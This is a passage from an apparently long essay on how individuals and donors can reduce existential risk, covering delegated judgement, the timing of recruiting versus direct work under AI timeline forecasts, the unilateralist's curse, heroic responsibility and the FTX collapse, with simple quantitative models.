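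A simpler explanation may be that Coefficient supports what it knows how to judge. This fits both the previous criticism and one from the opposite direction, by a critic who thinks Coefficient funds experimental work by academics because such work is fairly easy to assess, and neglects the theory needed to control far more capable systems. In the selection model, this preference is rational up to a point. If a funder's judgements correlate with project quality at r = 0.6 for research and 0.2 for advocacy, its best research pick is expected to be 0.92 standard deviations above the research average, and its best advocacy pick 0.31 above the advocacy average. The average advocacy project would have to be about 0.6 standard deviations better than the average research project to make up the difference. But the funder could hire a few people who know advocacy, and then its preference for research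 might disappear.

### Borrowed judgement

An individual donor can't hire staff, but she can rely on other people's judgment. She might ask a researcher she knows, copy the choices of a funder with a good record, or give to a fund or regrantor that decides for her.

Borrowing judgment from several people can work well. Suppose four advisers each rate projects, and each one's ratings have a correlation of 0.2 with true quality, which is low enough for a judge to do harm in the pessimistic case. If their errors are independent, the average of their ratings has a correlation of 0.38, which is high enough to avoid that harm. With ten such advisers, the correlation is 0.54. If all ten take their opinions from the same forum post, it stays at 0.2. Independence therefore matters to a donor about as much as expertise does, and she can increase it by asking people who don't know each other.

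Judgement becomes less accurate as it passes from person to person. Suppose an adviser's ratings have a correlation of 0.8 with projects' true quality, and a donor's impression of his ratings has a correlation of 0.5 with the ratings themselves. If her misunderstandings are unrelated to how good the projects are, her impression has a correlation of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 with true quality. A friend's report of what the donor thinks would be less accurate still. On these assumptions, nobody in the chain can judge better than the adviser they all ultimately rely on. If he knows nothing about the projects, their judgements are worthless too, however carefully each person chose whom to follow. The same is true when people defer to each other in a circle. If three funders each back a project because the other two seem keen, none of them has assessed it.

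Goldman and Levy both allow a novice to rely on other people's judgment about whom to trust. Goldman points out that once she has confirmed a few experts by their track records, she can ask them about others whose records she can't check. Levy holds that the five sources only ever extend trust from people one already relies on to new people. This works well if the people she first trusted are reliable, but if she began by trusting a charming crank, she will come to trust the people he recommends as well.

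Better tools would help with some of this. *We're building grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) describes a public database of AI safety projects that need money, with added trust signals, and a first round of $1 million for grants of $5,000 to $50,000. A donor could then see more than one opinion about a small project that no large funder has time for. The value of those opinions will depend on who writes them. Requiring reviewers to submit a rating before seeing anyone else's would also help. Newcomers still can't see much of the reasoning they would like to learn from, because grantmakers mostly keep it in internal documents.

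### Katharine McCormick and the pill

Perhaps the best-known case of an individual donor changing the world through someone else's research comes from outside existential risk. Katharine McCormick paid for most of the development of the contraceptive pill. In 1953 the birth-control campaigner Margaret Sanger took her to meet Gregory Pincus, a biologist in Massachusetts who was studying how hormones could prevent ovulation. Planned Parenthood, the American birth-control organisation, had given him small grants and then lost interest. McCormick gave about $2 million over the following years, and the American drug regulator approved the pill as a contraceptive in 1960.

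McCormick did none of the research, but she isn't a clear example of money replacing competence. She had a biology degree from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and she had paid for hormone research at Harvard since the 1920s in the hope of helping her husband, who had schizophrenia. She had worked with Sanger for decades, and she moved across the country to follow Pincus's progress and press him to go faster. Her formal training was half a century old (she graduated in 1904, a year before anyone used the word "hormone"), so she can't have relied on it to judge whether his chemistry was right. It probably helped her ask sensible questions and understand the answers.

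Goldman's sources would have given a novice mixed evidence about Pincus. Harvard's refusal to give him a permanent post counted against him, but he had a strong record of experiments on reproduction in rabbits, and Sanger vouched for him. Sanger was a nurse, not a scientist, so her endorsement rested on trust in Pincus himself and the people who worked with him.

McCormick had earlier paid for years of hormone research on schizophrenia, which produced no cure. She had the same education and persistence then, and presumably much the same judgement of people and willingness to stay involved. The two problems differed in how ready they were for a solution, which only deep knowledge of a field can reveal, and sometimes even that is not enough.

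The pill also gave her quick, clear feedback, which a donor to AI safety or nuclear security will rarely have. Within months, a trial showed whether women taking it became pregnant, and anybody could understand the result. If Pincus had been wrong, she would have found out while she still had money to spend on someone else.

### Learning first, or learning while helping

Andrew Critch of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports researchers, gave advice better suited to slow feedback. Raymond Arnold wrote it up in 2018 after several conversations with him. Critch advised people who take AI risk seriously to save enough to live on for a while, then spend weeks or months thinking about the problem and learning who is working on what. Arnold explained that people who mainly planned to donate should consider becoming useful for direct work instead. The study might lead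 to research, a job in management or operations, or a new project.

A commenter objected that studying alone without an income selects people by the wrong qualities. It favours those who can afford to stop earning, are very strongly motivated from the start and can bear to work alone for long periods. It loses people who get depressed in isolation, or who would come to care about the risk through an interesting research problem. A solitary student would also miss the many important ideas that circulate only in conversation, and would take the financial risk while other people got most of the benefit. Physicists don't learn their subject this way, and the commenter saw no reason why AI researchers should.

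Arnold replied that he hadn't meant solitary research, and that the advice was for some people at the margin. Mentors were scarce, he said, so for the time being the field needed people who could work things out for themselves. He called this filter necessary rather than ideal. The field particularly lacked people trusted to launch a project without constant checking. His reply answers the charge that Critch wanted everyone to do this, but it is a weaker answer for people who have no savings.

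An enabler can quickly make up for the time she spends studying. Suppose she expects to choose one project a month for three years, with r = 0.2, and the average project is neutral. Her 36 choices would add up to about 11 standard deviations of quality. If she spends the first six months studying and raises r to 0.5, her remaining 30 choices would add up to about 23. Studying would still be worthwhile if it raised r to just above 0.24. The calculation assumes that waiting does no harm beyond the six lost choices, and that studying improves her judgement of projects, which is plausible but hard to verify in this field.

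Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks people don't have to choose between direct work and capacity building, because each makes the other more valuable. He gives no figures, but mentoring shows how this can work. A researcher who mentors students can spot a hopeless project early because she has recently tried something similar, and her students can become her colleagues.

Newcomers' recollections offer some support for this. Neel Nanda, who now does safety research at Google DeepMind, had a careers call with 80,000 Hours while he was a student. The call was useful partly because the adviser introduced him to people doing the work, which gave him a much clearer idea of what it involved. The adviser had to know which researchers to suggest, but didn't have to be one. An organiser with little technical knowledge can similarly rely on mentors to choose their own students, though she still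 has to choose the mentors.

Ryan Kidd took part in the research phase of MATS and later had to expand the programme. He says the time to think and read widely during the research phase was crucial to that later work. Yet when he ranked seven influences on his career, he put the research phase last and the university group he had helped to organise first. That group introduced him to AI safety and taught him to manage projects. He probably needed both the knowledge and the management skills, and he got most of the knowledge by spending a few months among people who were better at the research than he was.

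## How does the time remaining change the choice?

The enabler who stopped to study for six months had three years to use what she learned. With the same figures, studying would have been a mistake if she'd had less than ten months in total. Recruiting also takes effort now and brings its benefits later, so the choice between strategies depends partly on how soon the danger will arrive.

### Build first, specialise later

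*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) gives one reason to do work late and four to do it early. The reason to wait is that people can better judge which work will be useful when the risk is closer. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may discover that another risk was larger, that regulation would have achieved more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway.

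His four reasons for starting early apply to different kinds of work:

- **Course setting.** If a movement is training specialists in one risk when it needs generalists, the mistake costs less the sooner somebody corrects it.
- **Self-improvement.** A degree is worth more at the start of a career because there are more years in which to use it. Ord counts only lasting gains that take little upkeep, such as skills or political influence.
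- **Growth.** Invested money might buy twice as much labour in two or three decades. Recruits can bring in more recruits, so an early hour of movement building might produce a hundred hours later, until the people who are easiest to reach have joined. Ord warned that rapid growth could also change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.
- **Serial depth.** Some research has stages that must follow one another, like the storeys of a skyscraper, and extra people can't make up for a late start. Ord was least sure of this factor, since the business examples he knew of suggested a lead time of only a couple of years.

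Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that early work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much as it would be later. He offered no calculation for either guess. Together, the two guesses could make a year of recruiting in 2014 worth a hundred times a year of technical research.

Ord's advice depended on having plenty of time. He relied on a survey of 174 experts by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their median date for a 50 per cent chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the leading AI researchers in the group. With 25 to 35 years left, he recommended building up people, money and influence over the next decade and leaving most research on specific risks until afterwards. He made an exception for early research that showed whether a risk was credible or helped to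 attract recruits and academic respect.

That decade ended in 2024, so even on Ord's schedule it is now time for specific research. He was right about nearsightedness, at least for technical work. Today's language models use a design from 2017, so nobody in 2014 could have experimented on anything like them. The field has also grown many times over since 2014. But people didn't really have to choose between growing the field and doing research. One commenter in 2014 argued that a movement needs something to gather around, and that people who only talk about doing research will attract others who like to talk about it.

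In January 2026 Toby Tremlett brought the essay back to the Effective Altruism Forum with a poll on whether the community should have put more into growth and less into research over the past decade. Only a few people explained their views. One thought the movement still lacked the talent and power needed for big problems, and that projects which were growing well had several times lost people and money to other things. Another, Clara Torres Latorre, said she answered as she did largely because she believes people who expect AI very soon have too much influence on the discussion, so her disagreement was at least partly about forecasts.

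### How many years does recruiting need?

A simple model shows how much depends on the forecast. Suppose that T years remain before the work stops mattering. Someone who does direct work throughout contributes T person-years. If she spends the first year recruiting instead, she contributes T − 1 herself. She also adds n people as good as she is, who would not have come otherwise and who start after a further delay of d years. They contribute n(T − 1 − d), so the net gain from recruiting is

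n(T − 1 − d) − 1 person-years.

With a delay of one year, recruiting is the better choice once T is greater than 2 + 1/n. The threshold is 4 years if she adds half a person (n = 0.5) and 7 years if she adds a fifth of one (n = 0.2).

The two invented training programmes from earlier fit this model. The optimistic one brought in two extra people, each half as productive as the organiser, so n = 1 and the programme needs just over 3 years to make up for the organiser's year. In the pessimistic one, n was 0.09, which needs about 13 years. But those recruits stayed for only five years each, so they would never make up for the organiser's year, however much time was left. If nobody stays longer than five years, recruiting produces a net gain only if n is above 0.2.

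Study works in much the same way. If a year of study makes someone a fraction g more productive for the rest of the period, her net gain is g(T − 1) − 1. A year that makes her 50 per cent more productive gives a net gain if she has more than three years in all.

### Forecasts made in 2026

Forecasters give very different dates for advanced AI, partly because they are forecasting different things.

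| Forecaster | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | An AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for that work | Median of mid-2028 |
| Eli Lifland, AI Futures Project | The same | Median of mid-2030 |
| Toby Ord | AI is able to take over the world and has doubled the pace of science and technology | Median of 2038 |
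| Expert panel, Forecasting Research Institute | AI outperforms top-tenth professionals at 90 per cent of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost | Median of 2050 |

Hassabis gave his estimate in October. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), he had said five to ten years as recently as December 2025. He has acknowledged that some of his urgent language is meant to make governments take the subject seriously. His definition comes from Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). The two dates for automated coding come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

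The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the panel's date on the assumption that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, summarises the panel's definition and contrasts it with the annual *State of AI Report*, which predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, so nobody will be able to say for certain whether that prediction came true.

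A precise definition of AGI can still test for the wrong abilities. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises one used on the forecasting site Metaculus because it includes robotics, which is lagging, and because an AI could meet it without being able to do most remote jobs.

Definitions don't explain the whole gap. Kokotajlo has also forecast when AI will match or beat the best human experts at nearly every kind of mental work, which sounds about as demanding as the panel's standard. In March his median forecast for that was 2030, twenty years before the panel's.

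Recent experience favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting political events, had expected much slower progress than occurred, AI experts somewhat slower, and leaders of AI companies slightly faster. This result suits Todd, who had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, though he includes himself among those who underestimated progress. Eighteen months of faster progress also can't show how much remains to be done.

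Here is what the model requires for each of four dates, counting from the end of 2026 and assuming that recruits start after a year and stay to the end:

| Years left | Recruits as good as herself that a year must add | Gain in productivity that a year of study must bring |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (2028) | No number is enough | 100 per cent |
| 4 (2030) | 0.5 | 33 per cent |
| 12 (2038) | 0.1 | 9 per cent |
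| 24 (2050) | 0.05 | 4 per cent |

Someone who was sure her deadline was 2028 should do whatever direct work she can already do, or give money to people who are already trained. A donor with the same deadline should give soon rather than spend three years qualifying for a better-paid job. If the deadline were 2038 or 2050, a year of study or recruiting would be worthwhile even with modest results, and there would be time to build a well-paid career and donate from the salary. The table doesn't show which forecast to use as the deadline, though. Automated coding in 2028 would change technical research a great deal, but a campaigner or a donor could still have useful work in 2029.

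Campaigners are also trying to change T. In its August update, the AI Futures Project said it assumes in its forecasts that AI will progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. A one-year pause would give a field of 1,000 people another 1,000 person-years. If a year of campaigning had a 1 in 500 chance of causing such a pause, it would be worth two person-years in expectation, twice as much as a year of direct work. These odds are invented, but they show why public action can be the better choice when forecasts are short, even if too little time remains for recruiting.

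### Can newcomers still catch up?

A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* thought that perhaps half the people who started in AI safety in the following year would never be as good at research as the best AI systems. The commenter expected AI to be ahead of these newcomers by the time they had learned to do research, and to keep widening the gap. Expecting AI to match top experts by about 2028, the commenter would already put less effort into the early stages of recruiting.

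In the model, this means T should end when AI overtakes the recruit, even if the danger arrives much later. If AI does better research than she can from 2029, she has about three useful years as a researcher, even with a deadline of 2038. An organiser who trains researchers would then need to add at least one extra person as good as herself for each year she spends organising.

The Coefficient Giving grantmaker who wrote the post replied to a similar worry about timelines that people, including some university students, often start doing useful work within a year of getting involved. She thought short timelines were mainly a reason against programmes for much younger people, though someone else said that even high-school students sometimes take less than a year. These are the impressions of people who run or fund such programmes, who probably remember the quick learners best. If the impressions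 are right, d is often below one. With no delay, recruiting at n = 0.5 breaks even after three years instead of four.

Another reply was that very little of the good that people in AI safety do comes from their research. On this view, most of it comes from helping others understand the situation and what might reduce the risk, and some could come from building tools that help countries or companies cooperate. The original commenter accepted that the argument applies much less to policy and communications, but expected that an AI agent could soon do the job of managing other agents as well as people without some minimum knowledge of AI safety.

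The studies of research agents suggest that engineering skills will lose their value sooner than the ability to choose good research questions. A newcomer with a year to prepare should therefore be wary of spending most of it learning to program. But people usually learn to choose good questions by doing research, and one commenter pointed out that mentors have little reason to work with someone who can't contribute to their research.

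### Planning for a range of dates

So far T has been a single number, but nobody knows its value. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord argued that because experts continue to disagree, we should spread our expectations over a wide range of dates. His median is 2038, but his 80 per cent range runs from 3 to 100 years. Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting AI soon, also has a wide range. His most likely year was 2028, but he gave top-expert AI only a 27 per cent chance of arriving by then and a 10 per cent chance of taking more than 25 years.

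A plan based on the median can go wrong when the range is this wide. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that one year is left, 40 per cent each for 3 years and 8 years, and 10 per cent for 25 years. These odds are invented, but they are loosely similar to Kokotajlo's. A recruit who starts after a year and stays to the end would then work for an average of

0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 6 + 0.1 × 23 = 5.1 years.

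At n = 0.2, a year of recruiting would bring in 1.02 person-years and just about break even. If the organiser had planned for four years, close to Kokotajlo's median, she would have expected to lose 0.6. Nearly half of the 5.1 years comes from the one-in-ten chance that AI takes 25 years. (It also depends on recruits staying that long. If they all left after five years, she would lose about 0.4.)

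Ord applies similar reasoning to writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have a real effect. He gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps 80 per cent of its value. On Kokotajlo's forecast, it would keep less than half. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for timelines. He reasons that a person's best option is often several times better than the next.

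Ord almost didn't write *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, because he feared that advanced AI was too close. Yet Ryan Kidd of MATS ranks it second among the influences on his career, and in Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey 12 of 329 people named Ord's writing among their top four. Ord's other example is Giving What We Can, which he helped to start in 2009 and which now has more than 10,000 members. Ord chose both examples from his own successes, and most books and new organisations achieve much less.

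These calculations leave out one advantage of preparing for AI to arrive early. Fewer people work on AI safety now than probably will later, so a year of direct work today may do more good than a year in 2036. Ord accepts this, and thinks that in some cases it outweighs the risk of finishing too late. He wants governments in particular to do more to prepare for AI arriving soon.

Longer timelines should also change how people work. By 2035, different companies may lead the field, the balance of power between countries may have shifted, and the public may feel much more strongly about AI. Ord therefore advises people not to tailor projects too closely to present conditions, and not to give up their principles to please whoever is in charge now. He also worries that people who name an early date will lose credibility when it passes. A campaigner can reduce that risk by saying that AI could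 arrive by 2028 but might well take until 2040.

### One person's bet and everyone's bets

Ord told Wiblin (2026) that he would rather see people specialise, with some preparing for AI next year and others for AI after 2040. It would be a mistake for everyone to plan for the same date, but each person does not have to divide her own time between short and long projects.

*Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* explains how long-term projects can go unfunded even if everyone has the right forecast. Each funder pays for the top few items on the same list of priorities. If those all help within ten years, a project that would take thirty gets nothing. People then stop proposing such projects, and funders conclude that there are no good ones.

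Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that AI arrives within ten years, and that fast projects help only if it does and slow projects only if it takes longer. With logarithmic returns, the best division of 100 people is 60 on fast projects and 40 on slow ones, but if each person backs the likelier case, all 100 choose fast projects. If 90 people already work on fast projects and 10 on slow ones, the value of one more person is proportional to 0.6/90 on fast projects and 0.4/10 on slow ones. That person would do six times as much good on a slow project, even though AI would probably arrive before it paid off.

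To use this argument, she needs to know roughly what everyone else is doing. Ord suspects that people who work on AI risk already lean too far towards early dates, but he admits that it is hard to see the full range of their work. She may find it easier to judge her own abilities. According to the essay, AI would kill everyone if it came in five years, and many people could do nothing to prevent this. It advises them to work on something that would help in twenty or fifty years instead of worrying that they can't help sooner. The essay's forecast, with a median around 2075, makes this advice easier to accept, but the advice also makes sense for someone who gives a long wait only a 20 per cent chance, because a project that might help in one case out of five is better than one that can't help in any.

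### Risks without a deadline

Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945, and a pandemic could start in any year. Work on these risks has no set deadline, so the value of recruiting depends mostly on how long recruits stay. If each one stays for 20 years, a year of recruiting needs to add only 0.05 of a person to produce as much work as it took. Keeping people in the field may therefore be worth as much as finding them, especially in nuclear work, where a large funder has left and experienced people may move to fields with more funding.

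Whether direct work can wait depends on when the danger comes. If all the danger from AI came in 2038, a safety method ready in 2037 would protect people as well as one ready in 2030. But nuclear war could happen in any year, so each year of delay leaves people exposed. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic war is 1 per cent a year, and a treaty would cut it by a tenth. Signing the treaty ten years sooner would avoid 0.1 percentage points of risk in each of those years, or about 1 percentage point in total.

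Ord's argument for waiting is also weaker for nuclear war. People can study existing missiles and warning systems, and they know far more about how a nuclear war might start than anyone in 2014 knew about today's AI. Engineered pandemics fall in between, because new techniques could change which pathogens people can make, but better ventilation and protective equipment would help against many of them.

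Political opportunities in these fields tend to come with little warning. The hotline between Washington and Moscow, for example, was set up only after the Cuban missile crisis. Using the next such opportunity requires a ready proposal and people who can argue for it, which is a reason to do both direct work and training in quiet years. AI timelines still matter, however. If transformative AI arrives in 2038, it will probably disrupt plans for nuclear and biological security too, so a project that needs twenty years might have only twelve.

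## What harm can individuals do when they act alone?

Somebody who thinks only two years are left may not stop to ask whether her plan is good. An outsider can act especially fast because no manager or ethics committee has to approve her plan. That speed is useful for a good plan, but it also means nobody is in a position to stop her from carrying out a bad one.

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner in Australia, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England. Many other people could have done the same but had not. He thought a few rabbits "could do little harm", but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses his case to illustrate a general problem. When any one of several people can take a step that affects everybody, the most optimistic of them determines whether it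 happens, so harmful steps happen too often, even if everyone means well and nobody is biased.

### How the curse works

In their model, an action has a true value V that nobody knows. Each of N people makes an estimate with an independent random error, and acts if her estimate is above zero. If V is negative, she acts wrongly when her error is larger than −V. Write F(x) for the probability that an error is below x. One person then holds back with probability F(−V), and all N hold back with probability F(−V)<sup>N</sup>, so the chance that somebody acts wrongly is

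1 − F(−V)<sup>N</sup>.

Suppose the action is worth −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. F(1) is then 0.84.

| People able to act | Chance that at least one acts wrongly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16 per cent |
| 2 | 29 per cent |
| 5 | 58 per cent |
| 10 | 82 per cent |

Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated most. As a group grows, its average estimate gets more accurate, but its highest estimate, which is the one that leads to action, gets further above the truth.

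Most of what outsiders do is too modest for the unilateralist's curse to matter much. The curse applies to steps that one person can take and others can't easily undo, such as publishing a way to make a weapon, founding an AI company or staging a stunt that discredits other campaigners. It also applies to grants, because a single funder can back a project that nine others have refused.

Szilard's warning to Roosevelt had a British counterpart. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and told colleagues, which Bostrom and his co-authors say set off the British bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat, but Bostrom and his co-authors think it may be too soon to judge whether he was wrong to speak.

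The percentages in the table are correct only if people's errors are independent. If all ten people always made the same errors, the chance of a wrongful act would stay at 16 per cent, but asking the other nine for advice would not reduce it.

### Three remedies

The simplest remedy is for the five people to talk before any of them acts. If they average their estimates, the standard deviation of the error falls from 1 to 0.45, and the chance of acting wrongly falls from 58 per cent to about 1 per cent. A majority vote reduces that chance to about 3 per cent.

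People who can't talk to each other can still allow for the unilateralist's curse. Each should ask what the action is probably worth if she is the most optimistic person in the group, just as a sensible bidder offers less than she thinks an item is worth. In one version of the model, the true values of actions vary as widely as the errors in people's estimates. Each person in a group of two should then act only if her estimate is above 0.54, and each person in a group of four only if it is above 1. If all four people follow this rule, the chance that at least one of them takes an action worth −1 falls from 50 to 9 per cent. If only one of them follows it, the chance falls only to 42 per cent.

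The third remedy is for people to follow a rule about who decides, even if they privately disagree with the decision, which Bostrom and colleagues call "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest person decide, would bring the risk back to 16 per cent. More sensible options are to follow existing laws and customs, hold a vote, or imagine how a vote would go. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop some genetic engineering experiments until they had discussed the dangers. The pause lasted until the Asilomar conference the following February, where scientists agreed on safety guidelines.

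### When everyone is waiting

Deference can also stop a good action. If all five people must consent to an action worth +1, and each wrongly objects 16 per cent of the time, the group blocks it 58 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues regard this as the same curse in reverse, and mention vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as possible examples.

An imagined vote is especially unreliable when people hide what they think. Ten engineers may each believe their company should slow down but assume the other nine would disagree. All ten then keep quiet, deferring to a majority that doesn't exist. They need somebody to speak first, and the AI employees' open letter was partly meant to do that.

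*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, argues that the world already has too much conformity, because people are loyal to their group, dissenters get punished, and better ways of doing things are hard to find. Its examples of people who did good by refusing to conform include Harriet Tubman, who led slaves to freedom, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged his fellow doctors to disinfect their hands.

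Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this in their 2016 paper. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret American history of the Vietnam War, and most people with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful solo acts better than failed ones, and that a fair vote might have included the public. A commenter on the post adds that many of Ellsberg's peers had taken part in what the papers revealed, so they were hardly neutral judges of the common good.

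A list of heroes can't settle the argument, because some mistakes do far more harm than others. If Semmelweis had been wrong, doctors would have washed their hands unnecessarily. The post allows for more caution about weapons technology, though it describes well-meaning individuals as a minor factor there. That exception covers much of the work on existential risk.

Vasili Arkhipov also acted alone when he refused to approve a nuclear strike, but he did so to prevent something irreversible. Suppose three officers each have an independent 16 per cent chance of wrongly favouring a launch. The chance of a mistaken strike is about 40 per cent if any one of them can launch, but 0.4 per cent if all three must agree. It makes sense to let many people veto an action that could cause a catastrophe, even though they will sometimes stop something useful.

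### Heroic responsibility

Eliezer Yudkowsky used the phrase "heroic responsibility" for the idea that a person is responsible for the outcome, whatever their formal role. In his Harry Potter fan fiction, Hermione wants to stop bullying at school, and Harry criticises her for thinking her job is done once she tells a teacher. He says that even then the teacher is "not responsible for what happens, you are", and that her job is finished only when the other students are safe.

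kuhanj, in *Taking ethics seriously, and enjoying the process*, a talk to organisers of student groups, makes a forceful case for this attitude. Nobody's job is to correct the course of society as a whole. If everyone waits for the proper authority, problems that belong to no authority go unsolved, and the harm attracts little notice because no one did anything wrong. The policy memo from the start of the report is a small example. A writer who thinks her job is to produce a memo stops when she has sent it. If she feels responsible for the decision, she phones the legislator's aide, and when that fails she looks for another legislator.

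A commenter on the talk thought the record of heroic responsibility was quite bad, even without counting the fraud at FTX, its best-known disaster. The commenter argued that 100 people who each solve 1 per cent of a problem will solve all of it, but if each tries to solve the whole problem and manages only 0.01 per cent, 99 per cent remains unsolved. The commenter also expected such people to cut corners, neglect management and maintenance, and take bets they believe have a 1 per cent chance of success when the real chance is 0.0001 per cent. kuhanj replied that far more harm comes from people who take too little responsibility, and had never heard of anyone leaving a useful job because it would not solve everything, though neither of them gave figures for the harm.

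*Heroic responsibility is morally neutral* (2025) argues that heroic responsibility makes people more effective at whatever they want. Martin Luther King took on a national movement and Osama bin Laden a global jihad, when either could have left the job to someone else. One commenter replied that trying hard to do right still shows moral strength, but agreed that people are also to blame if they take too little care over what is right. This seems correct, and it means that good judgement matters more the more responsibility a person takes. A founder who fears advanced AI may feel obliged to build it before someone less careful does. If several founders reason this way, each has a reason to go faster.

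A rival principle is subsidiarity, best known from Catholic social teaching and European Union law. *Catholic Social Responsibility* (Beabout, 2021) defines it as making decisions at the lowest social level appropriate to the issue. Applied to individual action, it means that the people best placed to deal with a problem act first, and others support them, taking over only if those people can't or won't act. An outsider worried about a dangerous laboratory would start with its safety officer, then try the regulator, and go to the press only if both failed.

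Subsidiarity usually gives an outsider a supporting role in reducing existential risk, because the appropriate level is often a national government or an international body. The principle is weakest when the people in charge of dealing with a problem are causing it. E. D. Morel was a clerk at a Liverpool shipping firm when he noticed that ships brought rubber from the Congo and went back with guns. He concluded that the colony ran on forced labour, left his job and spent years campaigning against it. But the unilateralist's curse can apply in such cases too, because an outsider who disagrees with an institution may easily persuade herself that it has failed.

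### A donor who harmed his cause

Sam Bankman-Fried was probably the most famous person to earn to give. He co-founded FTX, which became the world's second-largest cryptocurrency exchange, and promised much of his fortune to causes such as AI safety and pandemic prevention. FTX collapsed in November 2022. Customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried’s fraud conviction* (2026). Bankman-Fried had taken customers' money for property, political donations and investments, and falsified records to hide it. A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and he is serving 25 years in prison.

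Sam Bankman-Fried still disputes his conviction. In a September 2026 petition to the Supreme Court, he argues that FTX always had enough assets to repay its customers, according to The Block's *Sam Bankman-Fried asks Supreme Court to overturn fraud conviction* (2026). Exame's *Magnata fundador da FTX pede que Suprema Corte dos EUA revise sua* (2026) reports that many customers have recovered the full value their claims had in November 2022. The appeals court had already rejected his argument in June, holding that he defrauded customers as soon as he moved their money, no matter how strongly he believed he could return it, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026).

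His case only partly fits the unilateralist's curse, which concerns honest disagreement about the common good. He spent some of the money on himself, and he lied to his customers, so they had no chance to disagree. But a sincere donor could reason his way into similar conduct.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a donor provides $100 million of a cause's $1 billion a year. He can take a secret gamble with an even chance of tripling his contribution or losing all of it. If the value of funding grows with its logarithm, winning adds ln 1.2 = 0.18 and losing subtracts 0.11, so the gamble looks worthwhile. Now suppose that a loss would cause a scandal that drove away a tenth of the other donors' money. Total funding would fall to $810 million, a loss of 0.21 in value, so on average the gamble would harm the cause. This calculation leaves out the people whose money he gambled with, and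 their right to it is a sufficient objection by itself.

Some of the damage to grantees is fairly well documented. The staff of Bankman-Fried's Future Fund resigned within days and warned that the fund probably could not pay many of the grants it had promised. The strain then spread to other funders, including the Long-Term Future Fund. Damage to public trust is harder to establish. kuhanj writes of "unbelievable damage" and worries that effective altruism has since become too timid, but this is a participant's impression.

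### Who should decide?

Even an honest donor may have too much power over other people's future. The 2016 paper touches on this problem in its discussion of who should have a vote. If two of the three people able to act are in favour, but nearly all of the millions affected are against, limiting the vote to those three seems wrong.

Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that the most influential works on existential risk rest on what they call a techno-utopian approach, which combines three uncommon beliefs: that we should maximize total well-being, that we should hope for humans to turn into something better, and that the far future should carry overwhelming weight. They point out that Bostrom's definition counts a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction in a nuclear war, and they think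 few people would agree with this.

The people who hold these views are also unusual. The main research centres are in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of their funding comes from millionaires and billionaires. In a survey that Cremer and Kemp cite, under a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes total utilitarianism. Cremer and Kemp fear what they call "response risk", the chance that a narrow group will recommend measures that do more harm than good. They want researchers to state their moral assumptions openly, use a wider range of methods and put their proposals through democratic deliberation.

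Cremer and Kemp argue that existential risk scholars deliberately seek influence and have gained it, so they do more than offer ideas and leave decisions to others. A report by the UN secretary-general mentions existential risk, and a British think tank passes researchers' advice to the government.

An unusual view can also be true. Cremer and Kemp accept this but object to relying on only one such view when nobody knows which is right. Another reply is that people don't need unusual values to want to avoid a nuclear war or an engineered plague. Cremer and Kemp agree that many moral theories give reasons to prevent extinction, but the theories may still recommend different policies. Someone who counts trillions of future lives might delay a medical technology for fifty years to make extinction slightly less likely, while someone who thinks mainly of people alive today might refuse because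 many of them would die waiting.

Future generations can't vote, so giving everyone alive a say would not fully represent those affected. Still, the objection is strong against a donor who can fund a whole field, and much weaker against a citizen who writes to her MP, because she leaves the decision to someone voters can remove. It is also a practical reason to ask for advice outside the field, since people with the same background are likely to make the same mistakes.

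### What it costs the person

People who act alone may also harm themselves. In *Coming out of the trance of overresponsibility*, Holly Elmore of PauseAI describes how easily she comes to feel that saving the world is her job. She gets angry with herself for failing to persuade more people. She writes that the feeling is "a delusion of omnipotence", though it seems like compassion and duty. When she remembers that the threat is not her fault and that she never controlled everyone's fate, she usually cries and can then carry on calmly.

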